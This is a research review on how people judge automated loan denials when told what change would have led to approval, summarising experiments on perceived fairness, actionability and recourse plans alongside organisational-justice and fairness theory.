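- One wrote that the refusal was "due to insufficient bank balance", and another blamed insufficient monthly income.
- One wrote that the applicant would have a higher chance in future with 10% more monthly income.
- One wrote the same about asking for a loan 10% smaller.

Participants rated whether the decision was fair, whether the explanation was adequate (informational justice), whether the procedure was sound and unbiased (procedural justice), and how attractive the bank was as a place to apply. The published results imply these averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

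| | No explanation | Reason only | Named alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Informational justice | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Procedural justice | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

Giving participants any explanation raised their fairness rating by 1.05 points compared with giving none. Telling them what would have changed the decision raised it by a further 0.32 points compared with giving only a reason. About three-quarters of the total increase therefore came from a short reason such as "due to insufficient monthly income". Together, these increases moved the average rating from unfair to barely above the neutral midpoint. For procedural justice, the corresponding increases were 0.71 and 0.10 points.

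The evidence that naming an alternative has an extra effect is also weaker than the evidence that explaining has any effect. Langer and Valera intended each of the two bare reasons to match one of the two alternatives, with one pair about income and the other about loan size. By mistake, participants saw an old version of one letter, which cited the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so only the income letters match. The small gain in procedural justice was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether participants had ever applied for a loan.

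The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that participants may have been reacting to extra information rather than to having something they could do. A letter telling applicants they needed 10% more income gives them something to do, but it also reveals more about how the bank's system works than a letter that just mentions income. A future experiment could separate the two by including a letter that is just as precise but that applicants can't act on, such as one telling them they would have qualified if they were five years younger.

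Both letters with an alternative were prefactual, meaning they were about future applications. This wording also sounded like an invitation to apply again, which might by itself make a bank seem fairer. Everyone saw all five letters, which made the contrast between them as visible as possible. Binns and colleagues found their larger differences under the same condition.

Participants thought a smaller loan was easier to manage than a higher income, yet they found the bank that suggested the smaller loan less attractive.

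### Adding thresholds to what people already know

An experiment in which each participant sees only one kind of explanation avoids the problem of contrast. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, ran one with 397 people. They took a public dataset of 480 home loan applications, trained a model on 70% of them, and drew their cases from the applicants it rejected among the rest. Participants judged these refusals as onlookers, and the researchers varied how much they were told. Each group got everything the group before it had, plus something more:

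| What participants were told | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The company refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Also the applicant's data | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also how the factors ranked in importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three changes that would each have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The named alternatives in the last row raised informational fairness by a significant 0.38 points. They raised trustworthiness by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. So the alternatives helped even when people had no other explanation to compare them with, but mainly by making people feel better informed.

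Schoeffer and colleagues asked people whether they had enough information to judge if the decision and the procedure were fair, and deliberately did not ask whether they were fair. Feeling informed enough to judge a denial is different from accepting it. Some participants disliked what they learned, for instance that gender was among the factors. In the researchers' statistical model, giving people more information increased trust by making them feel better informed, but it also had a small negative direct effect on trust.

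Nearly half of those who commented on the alternatives found them appropriate, while a fifth doubted that the changes would make someone a safer borrower. One wrote, "The incomes are so close to the required that it shouldn't matter." This person objected to the figure that was meant to explain the refusal, as did the lab participant who thought a precise cut-off was mean. The methods for computing alternatives look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, so they will often produce near misses like this.

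An earlier pilot also asked about the procedure. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) found that the average rating of procedural fairness was 3.28 among people who saw only the applicant's data, 3.40 among those who also saw the ranking, and 3.91 among those who saw the alternatives as well. The increase to 3.91 is much larger than Langer and Valera's 0.10, but the pilot had only 58 participants across three groups. The difference between 3.40 and 3.91 was not significant, and the difference between 3.28 and 3.91 became marginal once the researchers adjusted for factors such as participants' gender. They urged "utmost caution" in reading the numbers, and the larger study did not repeat the question.

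In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl tested whether people judge an explanation differently when it comes from a machine rather than a person. They gave 196 onlookers the same explanations of loan refusals, including named alternatives. Half believed that an automated system had made the decision, and half that a human had. Ratings of informational fairness averaged 3.68 for the automated system and 3.47 for the human, although the researchers had expected people to prefer the human. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Some participants' comments suggested that they thought of a machine as free of emotion and favouritism. Because everyone got a full explanation, the experiment can't show whether naming an alternative helps more when a machine refuses the loan than when a loan officer does.

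### Explanations and appeals

If explanations mostly make people feel informed, they may need something else to feel fairly treated. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with two other things a bank might offer, human oversight and a right of appeal. The 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some versions explained the decision by giving the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. In some, a bank employee stepped in when the system was unsure. In some, Kim could either challenge the decision and supply more information, or ask a human to make a new decision. Kim wanted the money for a house in half of the versions and for a holiday in the rest.

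Explanations had a large effect on informational fairness (F(1, 260) = 74.21, p < 0.001). The possibility of an appeal had a clear effect on procedural fairness (F(2, 254) = 20.60, p < 0.001), but the kind of appeal made no significant difference. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The effects were about the same for the house and the holiday.

On the seven-point scales used by Yurrita and colleagues, each extra point in people's ratings of procedural fairness went with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, and each extra point of informational fairness with 0.27. These are associations between answers from the same person, so they have the same weakness as the 0.69 in the study by Binns and colleagues. Still, they suggest that explanations mainly affected informational fairness, which mattered less to overall fairness. When Yurrita and colleagues broke procedural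 fairness down into its parts, explanations clearly improved only consistency, perhaps because a list of factors and weights shows that the bank treats everyone by the same rules.

An appeal raised participants' ratings of Kim's chance to express their views, but the average stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, it was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. Some participants wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone at the bank.

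People seem to want an alternative in addition to the reasons for a denial, which is how most of these experiments tested it. Of the 133 participants whose version had no explanation, 115 wrote that the bank should give detailed reasons and 34 that it should offer another course of action. In a preliminary study, 58 people chose between explanations of a refused home loan. Factor weights and alternatives together were the most popular, with 43% of the votes. Alternatives alone got 16%, no more than weights alone.

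### When a public authority decides

A company can't choose another tax office the way a rejected borrower can try another bank. In December 2022, Naomi Aoki and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested reactions to decisions by public authorities. Their subjects were 1,200 senior officers of Japanese companies, according to *Profs. Naomi Aoki and Kentaro Maeda's co-authored paper* (2024), an announcement by the university's Graduate School of Public Policy. In one experiment, an algorithm at a ministry had turned down their company's grant application. In the other, an algorithm at the tax authority had picked their company for an inspection.

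GraSPP's *Explainable AI for Government*, the team's own summary, describes five conditions. People received either no explanation or one of four types much like those Binns and colleagues used, including the counterfactual type. Some types made people see the decision as fairer, more accurate or more trustworthy than no explanation did, except that none improved the perceived fairness of the tax inspection. The detailed results were not consistent across the two experiments.

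The researchers think that what people want from an explanation may depend on the situation. That would make sense here. A company denied a grant wants to know how to get the next one. A company facing an inspection may care more about whether the tax office suspects it of something, and telling it how to avoid selection next time could sound like advice on evading scrutiny.

The design may also have weakened the effects. Participants read a general description of the type of explanation the ministry would give, such as one saying what needed to be different, but did not see an actual explanation with figures about their own company. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much a policy of explaining denials appeals to people than of how they react to a specific explanation of what would have changed the decision.

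### People like alternatives better after bad news

Outside research on denials, counterfactual explanations are not especially popular. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had American participants choose repeatedly between two explanations on behalf of an imaginary consumer. One explanation was always counterfactual, and the other ranked the factors by importance in one of two ways. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each of the three formats added to an explanation's appeal, on a scale where the three scores sum to zero.

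When the decision was which advertisement to show someone, a simple ranking scored 0.77 and a counterfactual scored −0.44. A further experiment with 960 people used only loan decisions, and each participant saw either approvals or refusals. After approvals, the counterfactual format scored −0.92 for a laptop loan and −1.00 for a mortgage. After refusals, it scored −0.15 for a laptop loan, and the formats' scores did not differ significantly for either kind of loan.

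This is probably because few people who have just got a mortgage want to hear what would have lost it for them, whereas after a refusal the same kind of explanation tells them what would have got them one. But the evidence shows only that counterfactual explanations are less unpopular after bad outcomes, not that people then prefer them. Ramon and colleagues also state that they did not study whether people accept the decisions. An applicant could prefer one explanation to another and still think the refusal outrageous.

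People can also like an explanation more without learning more from it. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 volunteers used a simulated app that predicted whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Some read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Others read counterfactual explanations, such as that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three. Both kinds were meant to teach people how the app decided. Those who read counterfactual explanations predicted the app's later decisions no better than those who read causal ones, but they were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more.

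Nobody in that experiment was denied anything, so it can't settle why the five banks got the result they did. But it weakens one explanation, that telling applicants what would have changed the decision helps only because they learn more about the system. They might just feel that they know more.

### Fair treatment and the right to decide

None of these experiments measured whether participants thought the bank, insurer or ministry was entitled to make the decision. That belief is half of perceived legitimacy. Someone who thinks no company should be allowed to price a loan by postcode could say the lender had no right to decide that way and still rate everything else highly.

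The other half, whether the decision-maker decided properly, is close to procedural justice. The results suggest that telling people what would have changed the decision does little to improve this. Langer and Valera found a gain of a tenth of a point, which did not hold under a different analysis, and in the experiment about Kim the clear gain came from the right of appeal. The attractiveness of a bank and the trustworthiness of its system are even poorer substitutes, because both have more to do with whether people would deal with the bank again than with its right to turn them down. A lender that wanted to know whether applicants considered it a legitimate judge of their finances would have to ask them.

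### How large the effect is, and how stable

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison, because they used five-point scales and included people who had already received some explanation without an alternative. The table shows how many points the alternative added:

| | Five letters (138 people) | Loan study (397 people) | Pilot (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
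| Fair procedure | 0.10 | not asked | 0.51 (not significant) |
| Trustworthy system | not asked | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Fair decision | 0.32 | not asked | not asked |

The most consistent gain is in how well informed people feel, at around 0.4 points in the two larger studies. If one person were picked at random from each of the last two groups in the loan study, the one who saw the alternatives would report feeling better informed about six times in ten, and would report more trust close to half the time.

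The measure closest to acceptance is whether people think the decision itself is fair, and the evidence for an effect on that comes from a single experiment with a faulty comparison. The evidence is even weaker on whether people think the outcome was deserved. Binns and colleagues asked about this directly, but the style of explanation made a significant difference only for loans and only when people compared several explanations, and much of that difference came from the stories about other customers.

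None of the decisions had real consequences for the participants. Most were onlookers, and even the people who received five rejection letters were only imagining that they wanted a house. Langer and Valera expect alternatives to matter more to real applicants, who need to know what to do next. That may be right, but alternatives could also matter less to them. It is easy to imagine earning 10% more, but a real applicant knows what their employer pays and what their rent costs, and may find the suggestion insulting.

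Real applicants also have a stake in the result, and people tend to judge a process as fairer when it has favoured them. Yurrita and colleagues chose a fictional applicant partly to keep this bias out of their data. That makes an explanation's own effect easier to measure, but in a real denial the bias might outweigh a difference of a third of a point.

More recent work suggests that the effect may depend on the person and the recommendation, so an average may not be the right thing to look for. Budde and colleagues, in a 2026 summary of other studies, report that the more reasonable people found a recommendation, the more likely they were to accept the automated decision, and that a counterfactual explanation that doesn't fit a person's needs may do worse than a list of factors. In interviews for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants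 likewise rejected nominally small changes because they didn't think they could make them. If so, a bank that told every rejected applicant to earn 10% more would persuade some to accept the decision and annoy others, and the average effect would depend on who had applied.

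## Which alternatives do people find reasonable?

If the effect of naming an alternative depends on what it requires people to do, lenders need to know which alternatives to name. The usual methods search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, on the assumption that applicants will find it easiest to accept and carry out. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this assumption with 362 people in Japan who had jobs, had no existing loans and were interested in taking out a car loan.

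Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They entered 16 facts about themselves, such as their job title, daily working hours, score on an English test and use of LinkedIn. Two weeks later they all learned that an AI system had turned them down. The imaginary lender always refused loans above a quarter of the applicant's income, but participants never saw this rule. Each participant then received five plans for getting approved.

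The researchers built the plans from a database of 4,057 other people. For each participant, they picked five who earned enough to qualify for the participant's loan. For example, someone earning 3 million yen would be asking for 1 million, which under the rule requires an income of 4 million. Each plan listed how one of the five differed from the participant in details other than income. One plan changed as few items as possible, another made the smallest total change, and the other three were chosen at random. The researchers dropped 72 plans containing a change that the participant said was impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations.

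They measured the size of a plan in two ways, by counting the items it changed and by adding up the changes, each as a share of the item's possible range. For example, one plan moved a participant from ordinary employee to section chief, three of the nine steps on the job-title scale, and cut their working hours by one of six steps. It changed two items and had a total size of 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50.

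Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was "a reasonable explanation for the rejection" and whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues call the first rating acceptance, although someone could find the explanation reasonable and still object to the refusal. Acceptance had no detectable relation to the size of the plan, measured by either the number of items (p = 1.00) or the sum of the changes (p = 0.35). Willingness to act did depend on size (p < 0.001 for both measures). It was highest for the smallest plans, fell as plans grew, and then levelled off.

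The usual assumption held, up to a point, for what people would do, but not for what they found reasonable. One participant would work two more hours a day "in a heartbeat". Another, whose plan had 11 changes, wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan". Tominaga and colleagues conclude that methods should set a firm upper limit on the size of a recommendation, because beyond a certain point size is a poor predictor of whether people will act.

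### "That's it?"

Some participants found the refusal harder to believe when the suggested alternative differed only slightly from their own situation. One, who had a junior college degree, learned that the successful applicant had a university degree and asked, "That's it?" Another received a plan to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the plan the lowest possible rating. People in other experiments complained similarly about cut-offs that an applicant had narrowly missed. An applicant who nearly qualified has some reason to think the lender should have approved them.

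Large gaps could instead make a refusal easier to accept. One plan had ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president. The participant gave the plan the highest rating as an explanation, writing "The career is too different". Another participant, whose plan included a doctorate and two side jobs, rated it 5 out of 7 "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". These plans were useless as advice, but the person in the comparison was so far ahead that the refusal made sense.

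Tominaga and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate low ratings for small changes and high ratings for large ones, so the comments don't show how common either reaction was. The average rating was flat across sizes of change, which means plenty of people must have reacted the other way. The researchers also found that ratings depended partly on the rater, and they want future methods to account for these individual differences.

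A bigger problem is that the plans never mentioned income, the only thing that affected the decision. The researchers left it out on purpose, because otherwise every plan would have included earning more and they could not have studied a range of changes. As a result, a participant could have done everything in a plan and still have been refused. Participants were therefore right if they doubted that two hours of teleworking had led to the refusal of their car loan.

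The experiment therefore shows that a small change is not enough to make a refusal seem reasonable when the change has little to do with the loan. It can't show how people would react if the small change were to something clearly relevant. Langer and Valera's five rejection letters named relevant changes, to income and loan size, but the change was always 10%, so they don't answer that question either.

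### First reactions to the refusal

Applicants may make up their minds before they read about an alternative. In *The Impact of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions on User Perceptions*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) gave 534 people another imaginary car loan scenario, this time asking whether they accepted the AI's decision both before and after showing them a plan. The researchers report that people who rejected the decision at first found the plan less reasonable and less actionable, and ended up with a more negative view of the decision.

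According to NTT (2025), the Japanese telecoms company where the researchers worked, some participants' acceptance improved when they saw the plan as justifying the outcome, making the lender's criteria clear, proposing something feasible, or taking account of fairness and real-world circumstances. Of these reasons, only feasibility is mainly about how hard the change would be.

This experiment is also the source of the strong link between reasonableness and acceptance that Budde and colleagues report. They credit it to the version that Tominaga and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025. (Their warning about counterfactual explanations that don't fit a person's needs comes from Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.)

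Perceived actionability, by contrast, was associated with acceptance only at low levels, according to Budde and colleagues. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on whether people think they could carry out a plan at all, and much less on whether they think it would be easy. If that is right, a method that keeps searching for easier changes will stop increasing acceptance fairly early.

The link between reasonableness and acceptance is harder to interpret because first reactions may explain part of it. Someone who thinks a computer shouldn't judge them is likely to dismiss both the plan and the decision. The researchers could observe first reactions but not assign them at random, so the experiment can't show how much a better plan would have changed the same person's mind.

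People can find an alternative unreasonable for quite different reasons. Teleworking has no obvious connection with repaying a car loan. Borrowing less does, but the applicant may then be unable to buy the car. A doctorate might make someone a safer borrower, but most people with a full-time job can't easily get one. A bank's advice to find a better job may be relevant and practical but still insult the customer. Alternatives that require the same amount of change can differ in all these ways.

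### "Borrow less" and "change your job"

The clearest case of an easy but unwelcome alternative comes from the five rejection letters. Langer and Valera expected people to react better to a bank that suggested borrowing 10% less than to one that suggested earning 10% more, because they assumed that borrowing less would seem like less effort. Participants agreed that it was the more actionable suggestion, but this hardly helped the bank:

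| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Earn 10% more | Borrow 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.55 | 3.94 |
| Fairness of the decision | 3.21 | 3.37 (not significant) |
| Informational justice | 3.29 | 3.35 (not significant) |
| Procedural justice | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 3.20 | 3.00 |

Langer and Valera think, in hindsight, that this makes sense, because participants were imagining that they needed the money to buy a house. Asking for a smaller loan is easy, but if the price of the house stays the same, a buyer who borrows 10% less has to find the difference somewhere else or look for a cheaper house.

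Both suggestions scored above the midpoint for actionability, so the result also fits the idea that extra ease adds little once people think they could manage a change. However, Langer and Valera suggest that a 10% rise in income might feel more like a 30% cut in the loan than a 10% cut. They still expect actionability to help in general, partly because participants who gave higher actionability ratings also tended to find the banks more attractive (a correlation of 0.61). But that correlation compares people's averages across all five letters, so it doesn't show that a bank could improve its image by suggesting an easier change.

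Some people find a smaller loan acceptable. *GAM Coach* (2023) studied an interactive tool of the same name that lets people explore ways to get a loan and adjust its recommendations. Participants looked for at least one plan that would satisfy them if a lender had turned them down. One was "fine with the lower loan amount", another said the reduced amount was close to what they needed, and a third complained that the reduction was too large. Some preferred plans that would also improve their lives in other ways. Unlike the people with the five letters, the participants could look for a plan that suited them and skip the rest.

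People can also object to the wording of a suggestion. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2023), Singh, Miller and colleagues studied explanations that recommend a specific action, such as changing jobs, instead of only giving a target, such as a higher income. Langer and Valera report that participants acting as loan officers preferred to give applicants the more actionable explanations, but also thought it impolite to tell people to raise their income by changing jobs.

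Langer and Valera suggest that people disliked this advice because many can't simply change jobs. That may be part of the reason, but even someone who could easily change jobs might think their career is none of the bank's business. A lender can avoid the rudeness by giving only the income target, but then applicants have to work out how to reach it, and for many that will mean changing jobs anyway.

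### Personal limits

Some changes are impossible for anyone to make. In *What If (and How ...)?* (2021), Kirfel and Liefgreen studied explanations based on features that people can and cannot change, and concluded that actionability affects how people perceive a counterfactual explanation. However, Tominaga and colleagues point out that the participants were not judging explanations based on their own data. A person reading about someone else's income can see that incomes change in general, but has no particular reason to know whether this applicant's income could.

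*Designing User-Centric Metrics* gets closer to these personal limits. In its pilot, 20 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of plans for getting a loan. The researchers had scored the plans in two ways. One score added up the changes as shares of each feature's range, and the other also multiplied each change by a weight for how hard the researchers thought that feature was to change:

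> weighted distance = sum of (weight × size of change ÷ range of the feature)

Suppose incomes in the data span $100,000 and loan sizes span $50,000. Without weights, earning $5,000 more is a distance of 0.05 and borrowing $5,000 less is a distance of 0.10, so earning more counts as the smaller change. If raising income is three times as hard for the applicant, its weighted distance is 0.15, and borrowing less becomes the better option.

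Participants chose the plan with the smaller unweighted distance over the one favoured by the researchers' weights about 64% of the time. This is limited evidence for unweighted distance, because the researchers had picked only pairs in which the two scores disagreed, so poor weights automatically made the unweighted score look better. The weights were a poor fit for many participants. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, another thought education was the hardest thing to change, and a third put credit score last.

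The main study derived the weights from people's own choices. In an hour-long interview, 41 participants each chose between two plans for each of 25 imaginary refusals. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model, which ranks items from pairwise comparisons, to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In a second interview, participants chose between the plan that was easier by their own weights and the one with the smaller unweighted distance. They chose the easier plan 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly chose the other.

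This is good evidence that people differ in what they find hard, and that their preferences are consistent enough to measure. The researchers recruited mostly through university mailing lists, their own contacts and social media, so other groups may have different preferences. The choices show only which of two plans people would rather follow, not whether they accepted the refusal.

The second interview also tested how large a change people would accept. If someone would rather raise their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 than cut the loan from $10,000 to $9,000, the interviewer kept raising the income target in $500 steps until the person switched to the smaller loan or rejected both plans. One participant said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Another ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments.

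In 369 of these comparisons, participants found both plans acceptable only 32 times. In the other 337, they ruled out at least one plan. The personal weights predicted the choice in 27 of the 32 comparisons, or 84%. The researchers say this figure may be too high because they tested their model on the same study they had used to develop it. If most people find at most one of two plans acceptable, it may be more useful for a lender to learn what they would rule out than to estimate precisely how hard everything else is.

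The researchers also expected people to prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 over one of $5,257.29, but participants chose round and exact figures about equally often. The woman in the study by Binns and colleagues who disliked exact figures was judging whether a refusal was fair, not choosing what to do about one, so the two findings don't conflict.

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of actionability, and that many papers call a method actionable on technical grounds alone. It offers a questionnaire for rating explanations instead. Participants in its tests judged imaginary situations and couldn't act on the explanations, so their answers measure only how actionable the explanations seemed. One of the three statements on Langer and Valera's scale was that it would be easy to apply successfully in the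 future. Someone might disagree with it either because they couldn't make the change or because they didn't trust the bank to approve them afterwards.

### Can software learn what people find reasonable?

Interviewing each applicant for an hour would take a lender far too long, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to estimate what people find hard. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) presents a search method for cases where nobody knows in advance how hard each change would be for an applicant. The researchers compared its recommendations for 100 made-up people with those from the method by Ustun and colleagues. Human judges saw each person's data and preferences and imagined being that person. They found 60% of the new method's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the older method's.

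The judges mostly agreed with one another, but they had a description of the person's preferences, so "reasonable" meant little more than that an alternative fit the description. The better method failed to meet even this standard four times in ten.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, say that nobody had seriously compared the common ways of calculating effort, known as cost functions, either mathematically or against human judgement. They set out four tests of whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for measuring distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when large language models replaced human judges and supplied far more judgements.

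*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests AI models as substitutes for human participants in several kinds of research on explanations. One task adapts the Japanese car-loan experiment, using 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in a German credit dataset, but it covers only how willing people are to act on a plan. Tominaga and colleagues found that willingness fell with distance while reasonableness didn't, so a model that predicts willingness well could still be wrong about which plans people find reasonable.

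Language models may well be good at judging what people in general find difficult. But two people with identical entries in a lender's records can differ in what they are able to change. One might be able to get a raise by asking for it, while the other has already asked twice without success. No model can tell them apart without more information, and an applicant may not want to give it to a lender that has just turned them down.

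None of this work on effort addresses the participant who thought teleworking was irrelevant. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) proposes a search that also considers how relevant each feature is to the decision criteria. This could prevent some of the odder plans in the car-loan experiment, but the search can only choose among the features that the lender's model uses. If the model does reject people for teleworking too little, leaving that out will make the explanation more convincing but less accurate.

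### Offering several alternatives

A lender that can't predict which alternative will suit an applicant could offer several. Wachter and colleagues recommended this in 2017, and applicants seem to like the idea. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) includes a survey of 40 students and employees about what they would want from a bank that refused them a loan. The choices included a list of options and a plan that reflected their own preferences. Only 10% wanted a single recommendation or something the survey didn't offer as a choice.

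Longer lists have a drawback, however. Each plan describes another way things could have gone, and Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima suspected that thinking through many of these might be tiring or upsetting. In an experiment with 750 people, they varied how many plans each participant saw and how different the plans were from one another. NTT (2026) reports that when there were few plans, making them more varied increased benefits such as willingness to act, without adding psychological burden. When there were many, variety made the mental effort of comparing them more noticeable.

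A lender could keep the list short by asking applicants what to leave out. According to Budde and colleagues, people who could forbid or limit certain changes found the process less frustrating, while those who had to rank their priorities found it more demanding. This fits the interviews about thresholds, where people often had firm ideas about what they couldn't do.

Budde and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more satisfied when they can state their preferences, even though following those preferences doesn't consistently improve their reactions. They warn that having a say can by itself make a process seem fairer. A bank that asked applicants what they could change might therefore get better ratings even if its recommendations were no better. To find out whether the recommendations had improved, researchers would have to ask all applicants for their preferences and then ignore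 the answers from half of the applicants.

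## Why would a named alternative change how a denial is judged?

In one case that Binns and colleagues wrote, a lender refuses a man a £5,000 loan and tells him that it would have approved a smaller one. If knowing this makes the refusal easier to accept, he may just be glad to have a proper reason, he may expect to get a loan next time by asking for less, or he may blame himself instead of the lender.

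These mechanisms (information, control and blame) can work together, but they lead to different predictions. If the effect comes from information, it shouldn't matter who could have acted. "You would have qualified if you were five years younger" should work as well as the advice about a smaller loan, as long as it is equally precise. If the effect comes from control, the statement about age should have no effect, and the advice about the loan should help only people who can apply again. Onlookers should hardly react, since they have nothing to apply for. If the effect comes from blame, reactions should depend on whether the man could have asked for less in the first place, not on whether he can apply again, and onlookers may react as strongly as he does.

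### A fuller reason

Most research on how explanations affect perceived justice is about managers and staff. In the 1980s, Bies and Shapiro had business students judge cases of questionable conduct by a manager. Students who also read an excuse for the conduct thought the manager fairer. Other students recalled a time when their own boss had turned down a request, and those who found the boss's explanation adequate were less angry. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of such studies and suggests that explanations might help because people learn why and how the decision was made, and because they take the explanation as a sign of respect.

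Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how just people thought a decision was and whether they responded by cooperating, retaliating or withdrawing. Explanations did more good after bad outcomes than after good ones. In a laboratory study by Colquitt and Chertkoff a year earlier, people likewise felt most unjustly treated when they got a bad outcome and no explanation, while an explanation made little difference after a good outcome. So an explanation ought to help most when the decision is a denial.

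But a poor reason can be worse than none. Shaw and colleagues found this for inadequate explanations, according to Farthing (2011) in *Cognitions and Emotions*. In another study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, people who got bad news with only a polite message or an apology thought it more unfair than people who got no message. People judge a decision fairer when the explanation is detailed, and fairer still when the person giving it seems to care. A bank's automated letter won't convey much care, but it can give detail, and "10% less" is more detailed than "loan too large". On this account, a named alternative is just a better reason. That fits Langer and Valera's five rejection letters, where most of the gain in fairness came from a short reason.

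Results for algorithms are less consistent than the workplace studies suggest. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, cites one study in which explanations made a news recommender seem fairer, another in which whether they raised or lowered perceived fairness depended largely on the context, and a third in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference.

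A good reason may also improve an applicant's opinion of the bank without making them any less unhappy about being denied the loan. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether its procedure seems fair.

### Something to do next time

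A named alternative might also help because it gives the applicant a way forward. Some evidence suggests that counterfactual explanations help people make decisions, even though they don't seem to improve people's understanding of the system. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) report four experiments in which 731 participants saw an AI system's decisions about drink-driving or chemical safety, each with an explanation. Participants who read counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions no better than those who read causal ones. But when participants had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

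This is still very different from an applicant trying to reverse a refusal, and the experiments tested accuracy, not perceived fairness. The loan experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that an easier alternative makes the bank seem fairer. Langer and Valera's participants thought it easier to borrow less than to earn more, but this hardly changed their view of the decision. A weaker version could still be true, in which people need to believe they can do something but don't much mind how easy it is.

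Control also doesn't easily explain the interviews that started this line of research, because those participants were judging strangers and had nothing to gain from advice about reapplying. They may have been pleased on the stranger's behalf, but someone who says a driver deserves the result because of all those accidents is talking about what the driver has already done.

### Would, could and should

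In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Folger developed referent cognitions theory to explain when people resent a bad outcome. The "referent" is the imagined alternative that people compare with what happened. In experiments by Folger and his colleagues, participants received a bad outcome and could imagine getting a better one if the experimenter had used a different procedure. Those given a credible explanation were less angry and resentful.

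Folger and Russell Cropanzano later extended this into fairness theory. According to Farthing, it holds that people judge a decision by asking three questions, in any order. For a refused loan they would be:

- Would I have been better off if things had gone differently?
- Could the lender have acted differently?
- Should it have?

In the original theory, people see the decision as unfair only if they answer yes to all three questions, so an explanation can calm them by changing any one answer to no. A bank that refuses a loan because the regulator forbids it is making an excuse. It admits that the refusal is bad for the applicant but denies that it could have done otherwise. If the bank refuses because it won't push customers into debt, it is offering a justification. It accepts responsibility but denies that it should have acted differently. Shaw and colleagues used fairness theory to predict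 that excuses would work better than justifications, and found that they did.

In fairness theory, people judge a denial by asking whether things would have gone better otherwise, whether the lender could have acted differently, and whether it should have. A named alternative is neither an excuse nor a justification. It works against the lender on "would" because it describes exactly how things could have gone better, and it leaves "should" open because it doesn't defend the rule. Its power to calm people has to come from "could", where the letter shifts attention from the lender's options to what the applicant could have done.

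If the lender requires a score of 100 and an applicant scores 90, the applicant could have closed the gap by saving more, or the lender could have closed it by accepting 90. A counterfactual explanation describes only the applicant's change, but the applicant can also imagine the lender's, and a small gap makes that easier. This would explain the complaints about near misses. Applicants who fully understand the letter may calm down if they think "I could have saved that much" or get angrier if they think "they could have let that go."

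The experiments on fairness theory don't settle which reaction to expect. In three studies, Gilliland and colleagues tested job rejection letters with explanations meant to weaken each of the theory's three thoughts ("would", "could" and "should"). Explanations aimed at "would" and "could" reduced the sense of injustice, while those aimed at "should" had varying effects. Since a named alternative strengthens "would" and at best weakens "could", it might well reduce the sense of injustice less than these letters did.

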